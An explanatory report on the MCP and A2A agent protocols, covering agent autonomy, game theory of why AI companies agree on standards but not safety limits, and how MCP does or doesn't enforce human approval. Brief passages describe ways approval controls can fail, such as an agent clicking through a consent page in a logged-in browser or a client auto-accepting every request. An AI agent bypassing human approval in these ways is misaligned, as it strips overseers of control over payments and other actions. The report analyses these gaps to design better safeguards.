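The interviews are consistent with this. Khalfallah told TechTarget that Emerton used MCP heavily but did not yet use A2A much, though he expected that to change as customers automated more processes. Matthias Zieger of Digital.ai described a problem that discourages delegation between companies. If one agent passes a task to a second, and the second involves a third, the owner of the system that the third agent changes cannot reliably verify that agent's identity or permissions. Until the owner can do so, keeping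 a person at the handover is sensible.

No study appears to have counted how many human handovers A2A has replaced. For now, it is a reasonable prediction that A2A will make agents more autonomous at companies that will run many of them.

### Whether a large stock of tools pays off

A shared stock of tools should encourage companies to make agents more autonomous, because autonomy is more useful when an agent has more it can do. An agent that can work unsupervised for an hour is of little use if it can open only one folder. If it can also use thousands of business services, the same investment in planning, memory and error recovery is useful for many more tasks.

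This argument makes economic sense, but the evidence for it is weak. A later report from Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Tool supply and agent use have thus grown together, which could be because tools encouraged investment in agents or because better models caused both. AI companies also have other strong reasons to build autonomous agents, and none of the studies shows a company doing so because MCP servers were available.

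Adding more tools can also make an agent less effective, even if each tool works well on its own. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* calls this "tool-space interference" and gives the example of an agent system that can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line and an MCP server. If the system switches to a different branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch. Parts of the system may then work on different versions of the code, and the agent may waste steps on debugging or fail the task.

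The researchers examined 1,470 working MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. Of those servers, 32 had a tool called "search". An application that connects to two of them may not be able to tell the tools apart unless it adds its own labels. One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, which was more than GPT-5 could take in at once. The researchers also cite a finding that a large set of tools can reduce some models' performance by up to 85 percent.

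Errors were a more serious problem for agents working alone, because servers often didn't mark failed calls as errors. Of 5,983 results with no error mark, an AI model classified 3,536 as describing errors. Some messages were nearly useless, such as "error: job". A person watching would probably notice the failure, but an unsupervised agent could continue as if the call had succeeded.

Interference probably limits the number of tools an agent should load at once more than the number that should exist. Most servers in Microsoft's survey offered four tools or fewer, and the researchers expected models to get better at handling large sets. Applications can also load tool descriptions only when the model needs them. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent program, Hermes, that had access to all 44 tools on a GitHub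 server while sending the model only seven descriptions at a time. Hermes used about a third as much input as programs that sent the full list, although it also differed from them in other ways.

### Browsers and command lines

An agent can act on outside systems without MCP or A2A, by typing commands into a terminal or operating a website as a person would. If agents work equally well that way, the protocols add little to their autonomy.

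Alier Forment and colleagues tested this with a software task on GitHub. An agent had to find a reported issue, create a branch, apply and commit a change, open a request to merge it, and count the files in a folder. They ran the task with five models and seven agent programs, then checked the results in the repository rather than relying on the agents' reports. Two of the programs had no MCP support and used only the command line. They completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment, though one failed once in later repetitions.

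The other five programs ran the task with both MCP and the command line, and failed three of 19 runs with each. When the researchers left out the smallest model, three of 14 runs failed with MCP and one failed with the command line, but these numbers are too small to show that either method is more reliable. Still, agents could do this work from start to finish without MCP.

GitHub is a favourable case for the command line because it has a mature command-line program and models have seen many examples of how to use it. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) removed some of this advantage by giving agents the same possible actions through commands and through MCP in three simulated settings. Neither was consistently better. The model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP on household tasks, but 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP on a shopping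 task.

The command line can give an agent more freedom than MCP does. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) points out that command-line tools give an agent their full capability by default, while an MCP server exposes only the operations its developer has declared. A company that replaces an agent's open terminal with a few MCP tools may therefore reduce what the agent can do.

These alternatives matter most in software development. Stein estimates that servers for software and other IT work account for 90 percent of MCP downloads, so much of the protocol's measured use is in the field where agents could most easily manage without it. MCP makes a bigger difference for a service that has no command-line program and whose website is hard for agents to operate, such as an internal claims database, but few of those connections appear in public download counts.

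### What separate connectors would have changed

Without MCP, AI companies would still have connected their agents to outside tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably each have published its own format, and toolmakers would have decided which ones to support. The protocols should be judged against that alternative, because many of the benefits people credit to MCP would come from any connector.

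Without a shared protocol, connections to popular services would probably have arrived at about the same time. Every large AI company wants its agents to work with email, calendars and GitHub, and can afford to build those connectors itself. The difference would have been larger for less popular tools and smaller AI companies, because few toolmakers would write a connector for an agent with hardly any users.

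Google Calendar gives some idea of the possible delay. According to Stein, someone published an unofficial MCP server for it in December 2024, ten days after MCP's release. Anthropic added its own calendar tool to Claude four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August, eight months after the unofficial server. This is only one example, and volunteers could also have written a calendar connector for a private format, but that connector would have worked with only one company's agents.

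The advantage of a shared protocol may also have shrunk since then, because connectors have become easier to write. Stein found signs of help from AI coding agents in 6 percent of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. If an AI can write most of a connector, supporting four private formats instead of one shared protocol adds less work. Without a shared protocol, companies would still have had to arrange access and maintain each version, so it still saves some work.

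A lack of shared protocols would have most hindered handovers between agents from different companies. A company can write a private connector to a database without much help from the database's maker, but two agents can't exchange tasks unless both sides agree on the messages. Without A2A, companies would have needed a separate arrangement for each pair of suppliers, or would have bought all their agents from one supplier. Since such handovers still seem rare, this would have made little difference to the autonomy of agents so far, but it could matter much more in a few years.

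Some agents might even have been more autonomous with private connectors. Microsoft's researchers note that developers of the most capable agent systems had designed, trained and tested the agents and their tools together. An MCP server has to offer the same tools to every model, even though some need quite different instructions. Agents with private connectors could therefore have reached fewer systems but worked more reliably with them, and people tend to leave a reliable agent alone for longer.

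Without the protocols, the largest AI companies' agents would probably have taken months longer to gain their wider reach, and everyone else's longer still. The protocols' effect on autonomy is likely smaller, because better models and users' growing trust would have come anyway. The company running an agent also decides whether a person must approve each action, whether the agent uses shared protocols or private connectors.

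## Why agreeing on connections is easier than agreeing on limits

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP within five months of its release, although nobody inspected them or could have punished them for refusing. Choosing a different protocol would mostly have hurt the company that chose it. But a company that breaks a limit on its agents may well gain from it, at least for a while, and its competitors may not find out.

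Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a simple way to compare the two situations. Each party gets a number, or payoff, for every combination of choices. The payoffs below are invented. Their order determines which kind of game the companies are in, but the thresholds calculated from them depend on the exact numbers.

### Choosing a protocol

Suppose two AI companies must each support one of two tool protocols, A or B. Company 1 prefers A, perhaps because its engineers designed it, and company 2 prefers B. The first number in each cell is company 1's payoff and the second is company 2's.

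| | Company 2 uses A | Company 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 uses A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Company 1 uses B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If both use A, company 2 gets 3. It would prefer that both use B, but switching alone would leave it with 1. Company 1 would also lose by switching alone, and the same is true if both use B. Economists call this a coordination game. Each party does best by matching the other's choice, so neither gains by leaving an agreement.

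Company 2 can do better by giving up its favourite, B, even if it isn't certain that company 1 will use A. If p is the probability that company 1 will use A, then using A is worth 3p + (1 − p) to company 2 on average and using B is worth p + 4(1 − p), so A is better when p exceeds 0.6. For OpenAI in March 2025, p was well above 0.6 because Anthropic was already using MCP.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges uses the same kind of game to analyse AI developers who want their systems to be compatible. If one developer moves first, the other follows, because it has nothing to gain from a mismatch. If they choose at the same time, they may choose incompatible options. Repeated dealings can delay agreement, because a developer may tolerate a temporary mismatch in the hope of getting its preferred option later.

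The benefit of matching comes from network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use compatible products. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) describe what a customer will pay as r + v(y), where r is the product's basic value to that customer and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network with y expected users. Each additional user adds some value, but less than the one before. When two companies' products are compatible, y counts the customers of both companies instead of only one.

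Their model also shows why large companies often resist compatibility. Suppose v(y) is the square root of y, where y is the number of users in millions, and a small company has 10 million users and a large one 90 million. A shared network raises v from about 3.2 to 10 for the small company's customers, but only from about 9.5 to 10 for the large company's. The large company also loses its advantage over its competitor. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society.

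ChatGPT had far more users than Claude in 2025, so OpenAI had some reason to prefer a private format. It adopted MCP anyway, probably because MCP already had a stock of tools, which mattered more than the number of users. The payoffs in the table fit the market of 2025 better than they fit standards in general, because a company dominant enough to prefer separate formats would not be in a coordination game.

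A standard is hard to replace once it has spread. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) points out that the first users to move to a new standard bear a disproportionate share of the cost of temporary incompatibility, so an industry can stay too long with an old one. If the new standard wins anyway, the remaining users of the old one are "stranded". The cost of being incompatible with other users helps keep companies on MCP without any enforcement.

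### Keeping a costly limit

Now suppose the same two companies promise to spend three months testing each new model before releasing it. Both would prefer that everyone test, but a company that skips the tests can sell its model three months earlier.

| | Company 2 keeps the limit | Company 2 breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company 1 breaks the limit | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

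If company 2 keeps the limit, company 1 gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If company 2 breaks the limit, company 1 gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Company 1 does better by breaking the limit in both cases, and company 2 faces the same choice. So both break the limit and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if all kept it.

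Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply a table of this kind to AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They reason that a company will cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability that the other company cooperates. The payoffs are a if both cooperate, b if the company cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. They identify five things that favour cooperation, each of which changes one of these terms: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result when everyone defects.

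With the payoffs in the table, the condition becomes 3p > 5p + (1 − p), or 3p > 4p + 1. No probability satisfies this, so company 1 would do better to break the limit even if it were certain that company 2 would keep it. Trust alone can't make a one-off agreement of this kind hold, so the payoffs have to change.

The table may be too pessimistic about real companies. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, though they don't believe it. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The payoff of 5 depends on a large advantage from being first, which doesn't exist in every market. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

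Scholars of international politics drew the same distinction decades ago. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, recalls their view that choosing telecommunications standards was easier than cooperating in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that conventions are enough for coordination, while a dilemma requires ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating every cooperation problem as a prisoner's dilemma. He showed that the number of parties and the number of times they meet affect coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas differently.

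Arthur Stein also used a strict definition of a self-enforcing agreement, under which anyone who leaves must be worse off immediately, and because of leaving itself rather than how others respond. MCP fits this definition well, because an agent that stops following the protocol loses access to its MCP tools the same day. A burdensome limit doesn't fit as long as companies gain by breaking it, though they might still keep the limit if they expect competitors to respond later.

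### How long cheating can stay hidden

AI companies deal with one another repeatedly, so a company may give up a quick gain to protect future cooperation. Suppose that every quarter the two companies face the choice about testing. Each keeps the limit until it discovers a breach, and from then on both break it.

Let d be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives a quarter from now. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next quarter is worth 2.7 today. Keeping the limit forever is then worth

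3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

If cheating stays hidden for k quarters, the cheater gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every quarter afterwards. That is worth

5(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏ/(1 − d)

Multiplying both values by (1 − d) shows that keeping the limit is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ. Rearranged, the condition is

dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If competitors discover cheating after one quarter, d must be at least 0.5, rising to about 0.84 if they need four quarters. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) gives the same ratio for the one-period case in a model of competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

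dᵏ is the value today of one unit of payoff received when cheating is discovered. A company therefore keeps the limit if payoffs then count for at least half as much as payoffs now. Ordinary impatience poses little threat to this condition. A company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year would gain from cheating only if it stayed hidden for at least about seven years.

The more serious threat is a company that expects the contest to end soon. If it also believes that each year there is a 50 percent chance that one company will gain a permanent, unbeatable lead, the seven years shrink to about ten and a half months. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that cheating makes the cheater more likely to win, in which case it may never be punished.

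Askell and colleagues similarly worry that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may be more like a game companies play once than one they play repeatedly. Arthur Stein doubted that repetition alone could sustain cooperation between states, since a state that fears for its survival can't count on endless future rounds. An AI startup that depends on its next funding round is in a comparable position.

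### Which breaches reveal themselves

When a company breaks a protocol, the connection usually fails. If the online shop's support agent sent the customer database a request in a private format, the server would reject it and the shop would know within seconds. In the calculation above, k is close to zero. The shop would also suffer most of the harm, so the database's owner would not need to punish it.

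This applies only to the parts of a protocol that the other side needs. A call still goes through if the server fails to mark its errors or the host never lets a person deny the call. Companies can therefore follow the message format closely while ignoring MCP's advice about human control.

A broken limit can stay hidden much longer. A billing agent that skips the clerk's approval still reports the refund as complete. A company that skips safety tests does so inside its own offices and data centres, and the resulting model may behave well for months.

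Companies can also disagree in good faith about whether one of them has broken an agreement. Askell and colleagues note that an unclear agreement may have no "bright line" between keeping and breaking it, and that a company may unintentionally invest too little in safety. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (2016), an article on cooperation among organisations, counts lapses in quality control as defection, alongside openly taking a partner's knowledge. A company that promised three months of tests could run easier ones, or assign fewer people to them, and sincerely believe it had kept its word.

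Audits make discovery more likely. Suppose competitors discover ongoing cheating at the end of each quarter with probability q. With the same payoffs, the limit holds if d is at least 1/(1 + q). Young assumes that an audit catches a breach 80 percent of the time. If auditors visit every quarter, d must be at least 0.56, slightly more than the 0.5 needed when discovery is certain. If the chance of a visit in any quarter is only one in four, q falls to 0.2 and d must be at least 0.83. Accurate audits can therefore lose most of their benefit if they are infrequent.

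Young also proposes automatic sanctions within 72 hours of a verified breach. That would prevent long arguments about how to respond, but it wouldn't shorten the time needed to notice and verify the breach.

A large enough penalty could protect the limit even if the companies cared little about future cooperation. In the payoff table, a company that breaks the limit alone gets 5 instead of 3, so an expected penalty above 2 removes the gain. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the chance of being caught is 80 percent, the penalty must exceed 2.5, but if it is 10 percent, the penalty must exceed 20, which is four times what the company earns that quarter.

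A penalty that is too small can create a new problem, in which each company tries to be the one that breaks the limit while the other keeps it. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a company would still break the limit if its competitor kept it, because 3.5 is more than 3. But it would keep the limit if its competitor broke it, because 0 is better than −0.5.

### What a holdout can do

A protocol can succeed even if some companies don't adopt it. Katz and Shapiro observe that a network may consist of only some of the firms in a market, as when a group of computer makers adopts a common operating system. If four of five AI companies support MCP, a toolmaker can reach the customers of all four with one server. The fifth company's customers have fewer tools to choose from, so staying out mostly hurts that company.

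A company that refuses a limit can benefit from everyone else's restraint by releasing its models sooner and taking customers from the companies that are waiting. As it does so, the others lose more by waiting, and some of them may stop.

One holdout can also defeat the purpose of a development limit. Suppose five companies agree to delay any model that can break into widely used software, and one of them releases such a model anyway. The public then faces the danger the other four were trying to prevent. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. With ten companies, it is 35 percent.

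Conduct limits are less fragile. If four of five companies require a person to approve large payments, the rule protects their customers whatever the fifth does. The fifth may attract people who find approvals annoying, but its agents don't make the other companies' agents less safe.

The holdout problem is prominent in the public debate about slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition for an international framework. In it, they acknowledged that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. American companies and officials also feared that China would take the lead, and an agreement among American companies would not remove that fear.

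Others can sometimes make holding out more expensive. *Earth stewardship* (2022) credits part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to the threat of trade restrictions against countries that did not join. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing access to more of the world's trade. This gave the treaty something like the network effect of a technical standard.

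AI companies would struggle to make the same threat with MCP or A2A. Both have open licences, so a company expelled from the Agentic AI Foundation could keep using them. If a company rejected a limit, toolmakers could refuse to serve its agents and cloud providers could refuse to run them. That would hurt the company, but competitors that organised a joint refusal would expose themselves to antitrust claims.

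### From easy standards to harder ones

Agreeing on protocols could still make agreement on limits more likely. Rival companies now have a shared venue in the Agentic AI Foundation, and some of their engineers have worked together. These relationships make it easier to start talking about limits. They may also help after an ambiguous event, since Askell and colleagues note that some willingness to forgive can stop a mistake from setting off a cycle of distrust.

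A more ambitious idea is to move step by step from standards that companies welcome to ones that they resist. For agents, the steps might be:

1. Agree on a common format for recording what an agent does.
2. Require every company to keep those records.
3. Let an outside assessor read them.
4. Prohibit certain actions that the records would reveal.

Researchers have considered a similar approach to disputes between neighbouring countries. *Environmental Resource Management in Borderlands* (2015) discusses a theory in which two countries first cooperate on managing natural resources, because both want to avoid the alternative, and their success builds confidence to cooperate in other areas. The article calls the expectation that cooperation will spread "a leap of faith".

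The calculations above suggest when that leap is reasonable. Good working relationships raise p, the probability that each company expects the other to cooperate. But in the one-off prisoner's dilemma, no value of p makes cooperating the better choice, so goodwill alone won't get companies from the first step to the fourth. The records could do more, because if they cut the time it takes to discover cheating from four quarters to one, the discount factor needed to sustain the limit would fall from about 0.84 to 0.5.

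The step-by-step approach is therefore most promising when early standards make later breaches easier to see. It would probably first meet serious resistance at the third step. A common format saves everyone work, but an assessor who reads the records might find weak safeguards or learn how a company's customers use its product. A company that expects its records to be assessed might resist even the first step.

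The main reason to doubt that companies will agree on limits is that they agreed on protocols because doing so enlarged their market. Three months of extra testing would make a company's product safer but also delay it, and competitors could use the delay to win over its customers.

The success is also weak evidence because even very uncooperative companies might have agreed on a protocol. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the AI industry can sustain costly limits, and that it would adopt a shared protocol 95 percent of the time if it can and 85 percent of the time if it can't. Seeing the industry adopt a protocol should then raise the 30 percent only to about 32 percent. These figures are invented too, but the increase will be small whenever the industry is almost as likely to adopt a protocol if it can't sustain limits as if it can.

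Young argues, more hopefully, that safety also has network effects. Shared research and systems for checking compliance become more valuable as more developers contribute to them. This is plausible for some kinds of safety work, such as a common list of malicious MCP servers, which improves as more companies report to it.

But sharing safety research doesn't require anyone to hold back a product. A company could use everyone else's findings and still release its next model early. To deter this, Young proposes that members pool their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. That would be a powerful sanction, but competitors would first have to share their most valuable property, which looks harder to agree on than most of the limits it would protect.

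### Limits that companies could want to keep

Some limits are not prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose a company that breaks the testing agreement alone gets 2 instead of 5, because customers avoid untested models or because the company fears what such a model might do. The other payoffs stay the same. The company now does better by keeping the limit if its competitor keeps it (3 instead of 2), but still does better by breaking it if its competitor breaks it (1 instead of 0).

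This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if it is confident that the others will too. Holding back is the better choice when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), or when p, the probability that the other party holds back, is greater than 0.5. A company should therefore keep the limit if it thinks its competitor probably will, but not if it thinks its competitor probably won't.

Askell and colleagues consider this assurance game, which they call a stag hunt, easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. Any change that would solve the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but the reverse isn't true. Better information may be enough to solve the assurance game, and the working relationships formed around MCP could help provide it.

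Some companies may want to test their models as long as others do, while another would skip the tests regardless. Arthur Stein argued that an agreement in such a mixed case has to impose different requirements, restraining the parties that would always defect and showing the rest that the restraint is working. A company that advertises its caution may therefore add little to an agreement by promising to be cautious, since the others mainly need a promise from its least cautious competitor.

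The table applies this reasoning to five possible limits. The last column is a judgement based on likely incentives, and a change in the market could alter it.

| Possible limit | What a company gains by breaking it alone | Most similar game |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for permission requests | Almost nothing, because other companies' software can't read its requests | Coordination |
| Sharing reports of malicious servers | Less work, but others may stop sharing with it | Assurance |
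| Human approval for large payments | Faster service, but more blame for mistakes | Assurance if customers punish mistakes, otherwise prisoner's dilemma |
| Three months of tests before release | Earlier sales | Prisoner's dilemma, unless the company fears an early release |
| A ceiling on model capability | A lead that competitors may never close | Prisoner's dilemma with a severe holdout problem |

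Permission formats are the closest to MCP. Suppose a shop lets its billing agent pay refunds of up to $100 until the end of the week. With a common format, the agent could show that permission to any payments system, and the system could reject a refund of $150. Every company would benefit from being able to read the others' permissions, and a company that used a private format would have agents that couldn't get work done.

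However, the format would not require anyone to grant narrow permissions. Another shop could use it to let its agent pay any amount to anyone. Such a format is easy to agree on partly because it lets each company decide how strict to be.

A ceiling on capability could become an assurance game if everyone knew exactly where disaster would begin. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) shows why with the example of a large country that believes warming beyond a known threshold would cause a catastrophe. If the country is confident that enough others will cut their emissions, it has a selfish reason to cut its own, because its cuts will help prevent the catastrophe. But when countries are uncertain where the threshold lies, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The article cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people facing that uncertainty were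 unlikely to cooperate.

The knowledge would have to be quite precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) suggests that the uncertainty may need to fall to between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold's value, or between 0.2 and 0.6 degrees for a threshold of 2°C. AI companies are much further from this, since they have no agreed scale for measuring how dangerous a model is, let alone a known threshold on it.

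They could instead tie a limit to a specific event, such as a model completing a cyberattack in an agreed test without human help. That line would be clear enough that a company couldn't cross it and honestly claim it hadn't. But the companies would have a selfish reason to stop there only if they believed the danger began at about that point. A company that thought the test was too cautious would still see an advantage in going further.

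## Which limits the protocols can carry

MCP and A2A are an obvious place to put common limits on AI agents, because rival companies already build products that follow them. The protocols can carry limits on access fairly well, since a server can refuse any request that lacks the right credentials. They carry limits on conduct much less well. MCP recommends human approval of tool calls but doesn't require it, and even a requirement would work only if the company running the agent applied it.

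### What MCP requires and what it recommends

MCP's specification follows a convention common in internet standards, which gives certain words special meanings only when they are written in capitals. "MUST" marks a requirement, so software that ignores it does not conform. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, which developers can depart from if they have a good reason.

A draft of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, so it isn't binding under the document's own convention. The page on tools in the final version uses capitals, but only for a "SHOULD". The draft also states that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level. This is hard to avoid, because a server receives the same `tools/call` message whether or not a person approved it.

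| Subject | What MCP requires | What it recommends or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a tool call | Nothing | A person who sees the inputs first and can deny the call |
| Requests for user input | Clients that support them must show which server is asking and let the user decline | Whether to support them |
| Authorization | Web servers that adopt it must reject credentials meant for other servers | Whether to adopt it, and how narrow to make permissions |
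| Protection inside the server | Access controls, input checks and a cap on the rate of calls | How strict to make them |
| Labels describing a tool's behaviour | Clients must distrust them unless they trust the server | Which servers to trust |

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), warns that many implementations have used this freedom to omit authentication entirely. It adds that a server can often change what it does after a user approves it, without new approval. The guidance gives no counts for these problems. It came out two months before the July revision, but that revision left both authorization and human approval optional.

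### Asking a person during a call

The `input_required` reply is the nearest thing MCP has to a built-in approval step. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways to use it. In one, called form mode, the client shows the user a question and sends back the answer, marked "accept", "decline" or "cancel". The server has no independent evidence that a person chose the answer. A careless or dishonest developer could build a client that replies "accept" to every request.

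In URL mode, the user agrees to open a web page and interacts with the server there. The client doesn't receive the outcome directly. It resends the original call, and the server checks its own records to see whether the user has finished. Servers must use this mode when they need passwords or payment credentials.

URL mode gives better evidence of human approval, because the server's operator controls the page and can make the user log in. It still isn't proof, because an agent that controls a logged-in browser might be able to click through the page itself.

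Both modes work only if the client supports them, and a server must not send a question that the client can't display. A cautious operator would have its server refuse a risky call from such a client, but another operator might let the call go ahead without asking anyone.

### How authorization limits access

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, the system behind many pages that let a user connect one online account to another. Suppose the online shop's billing agent wants to use a payments server for the first time:

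1. The client sends a request without credentials. The payments server rejects it and points the client to an authorization server, a separate program that grants permissions.
2. An employee logs in to the authorization server and approves particular permissions, called scopes, such as `refunds:write`.
3. The authorization server issues an access token, which the client attaches to every later request.
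4. The payments server checks that the token is valid, is meant for this server and covers the requested operation.

The payments server enforces this limit by itself. It denies access to any client that ignores the rules, so nobody has to trust the company that built the client.

Authorization can also carry a crude conduct limit. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets a server decide which scopes a request needs based on its details. The payments server could accept `refunds:write` for an $80 refund but require a second scope, `refunds:large`, for a $620 one. The client would then return to the authorization server to request wider permission.

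But permission to make large refunds is different from approval of one refund. If the token lasts an hour, the agent could make several more in that time. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because the specification recommends that clients keep their earlier scopes when they request new ones.

### How rivals tightened access in July 2026

The July 2026 revision is a small example of competitors jointly accepting a stricter access limit. Its most important authorization change affects clients that use several authorization servers. After a user grants permission, the client receives a one-time code and exchanges it for a token. A dishonest server could exploit confusion about which server had issued the code.

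Clients must now record which authorization server they are using before they send the user to it. If the reply names its issuer, the client must check that the issuer matches the recorded server before using the authorization code. Authorization servers "SHOULD" name themselves, but this is not yet required. If a server sends no name and has never advertised that it does, the client proceeds as before and the weakness remains. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision. Introducing the client check first gives operators time to adapt without cutting off their users.

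The revision also prohibits clients from using credentials issued by one authorization server with another server. It starts to phase out a method of automatic client registration in favour of a document about the client that its developer publishes at a web address.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements of this kind and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. Companies had used the same practices in their other login systems for years, which probably made agreement easier. The incentives probably helped too, since a company that skips the issuer check puts its own customers' accounts at risk and gains almost nothing over its competitors.

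Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft all endorsed the release, but the statements Model Context Protocol published from them mostly praised the stateless design. The announcement doesn't attribute the authorization changes to particular companies. The release is therefore better evidence that rivals will accept a stricter common rule than that they can negotiate one that hurts some of them. The changes also affect only how an agent gets access, so an agent with a valid token can do as much with it as before.

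### Signed Agent Cards in A2A

A2A's main tool for establishing identity is the signed Agent Card. An agent's operator signs the card with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the card. The shop's support agent could therefore confirm that the billing agent's card came from the company it expected. A2A does not require operators to sign their cards, so the shop has to decide whether to deal with agents whose cards are unsigned.

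A signature could also make a promise easier to enforce. If the billing company stated on its signed card that a person approves every payment above $500, it could not plausibly deny the statement later, and the shop could cite it in a dispute. The signature wouldn't show that anyone approved a payment. For now this would help few people on the open web, where valid Agent Cards are still rare.

### A study of what the protocols leave out

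Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for a wider set of rules. They read the specifications of five protocols and checked each for six functions:

- **Membership:** admitting agents to a group, removing them and giving them roles.
- **Deliberation:** exchanging and challenging arguments in a structured way.
- **Voting:** combining the agents' positions into a decision.
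- **Dissent preservation:** keeping minority views in the record of that decision.
- **Human escalation:** setting out when and how a decision goes to a person.
- **Audit:** keeping tamper-evident records from which someone could reconstruct the decision.

A protocol got two points for supporting a function fully and one for supporting it partly, so the maximum was 12.

| Protocol | Purpose | Score | Partial support for |
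|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | 1 | Audit |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | 1 | Membership |
| Agent Communication Protocol (IBM) | Exchanging structured messages | 2 | Membership, deliberation |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages between agents | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004 | Recording agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | 2 | Membership, audit |

No protocol fully supported any function, and none had even partial support for voting, dissent preservation or human escalation.

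The criteria are for groups of agents that decide things together, so the low totals are a less serious problem than they seem. In the study's example, five agents judge whether a system meets compliance requirements, using sealed votes and a record of who disagreed. The shop's billing agent does not need to vote, and for a limit on a single agent, the results on human escalation and audit matter most.

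MCP's zero for human escalation seems harsh. Kang and Diponegoro considered its requests for user input but gave them no credit, because the protocol doesn't define when a decision has to go to a person with authority over it. They are right that MCP leaves that choice to the server. But they define "partial" as meeting some of a requirement, and a standard way to ask a person a question seems to qualify. The zero gives MCP the same score as protocols that have no such feature.

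Parts of the study are also out of date. It assessed the November 2025 version of MCP, which earned its one point partly for sessions, which the July revision removed. IBM had merged its protocol into A2A ten months before the study appeared. As Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge, they assessed only the specifications, so companies may have built good controls on top of protocols that scored badly.

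Kang and Diponegoro's most useful finding may be that nobody had proposed an A2A extension for governance. Anyone can use an extension to add new requirements or message types to A2A, and they believe all six functions could in theory be added this way. A2A's users seem either not to want these functions yet or to prefer building them privately.

### One payment rule in four places

Suppose the shop adopts a conduct limit that requires a person to approve any payment above $500. The billing agent's model has just chosen to refund a customer the $620 they are owed. The shop could apply the limit in the host, in the payments server, through a protocol extension or at the payment provider.

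The billing agent's host can enforce the limit by pausing before its client sends a payment request, so that a clerk can approve or refuse it. The host has the whole conversation, so it can show the clerk why the agent is requesting the payment. It can also check every tool the agent uses. But the company running the agent can switch the pause off, and nobody outside the company would notice. The host also has to recognise which tools make payments, which is hard when each developer names and describes tools differently.

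If the rule is in the payments server, the server reads the amount and replies with `input_required` to ask for approval. The rule then covers every agent that uses the server, whichever company built it. But the request goes to whoever is using the client, and if that is the customer who wants the refund, her approval is worthless. The server's operator would do better to send the request to a page where only the shop's managers can log in.

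A company could also check the amount at a gateway between the client and the server. Model Context Protocol lets a server's developer copy selected inputs into the headers that gateways read. Copied numbers must be whole, so the developer would express the amount in cents. The gateway would then stop a payment of 62,000 cents because it exceeds the limit of 50,000. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a related control that limits how many tool calls each agent can make.

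Developers could use a protocol extension to define a standard record of who approved a payment, for how much and when. The client would attach this record to the request, and the server would reject any large payment without one. Model Context Protocol (2026) has created a formal process for making experimental extensions official. Even official extensions are optional, though, and work only if both client and server support them. If the client doesn't support the extension, the server's operator must either lose the transaction or drop the rule.

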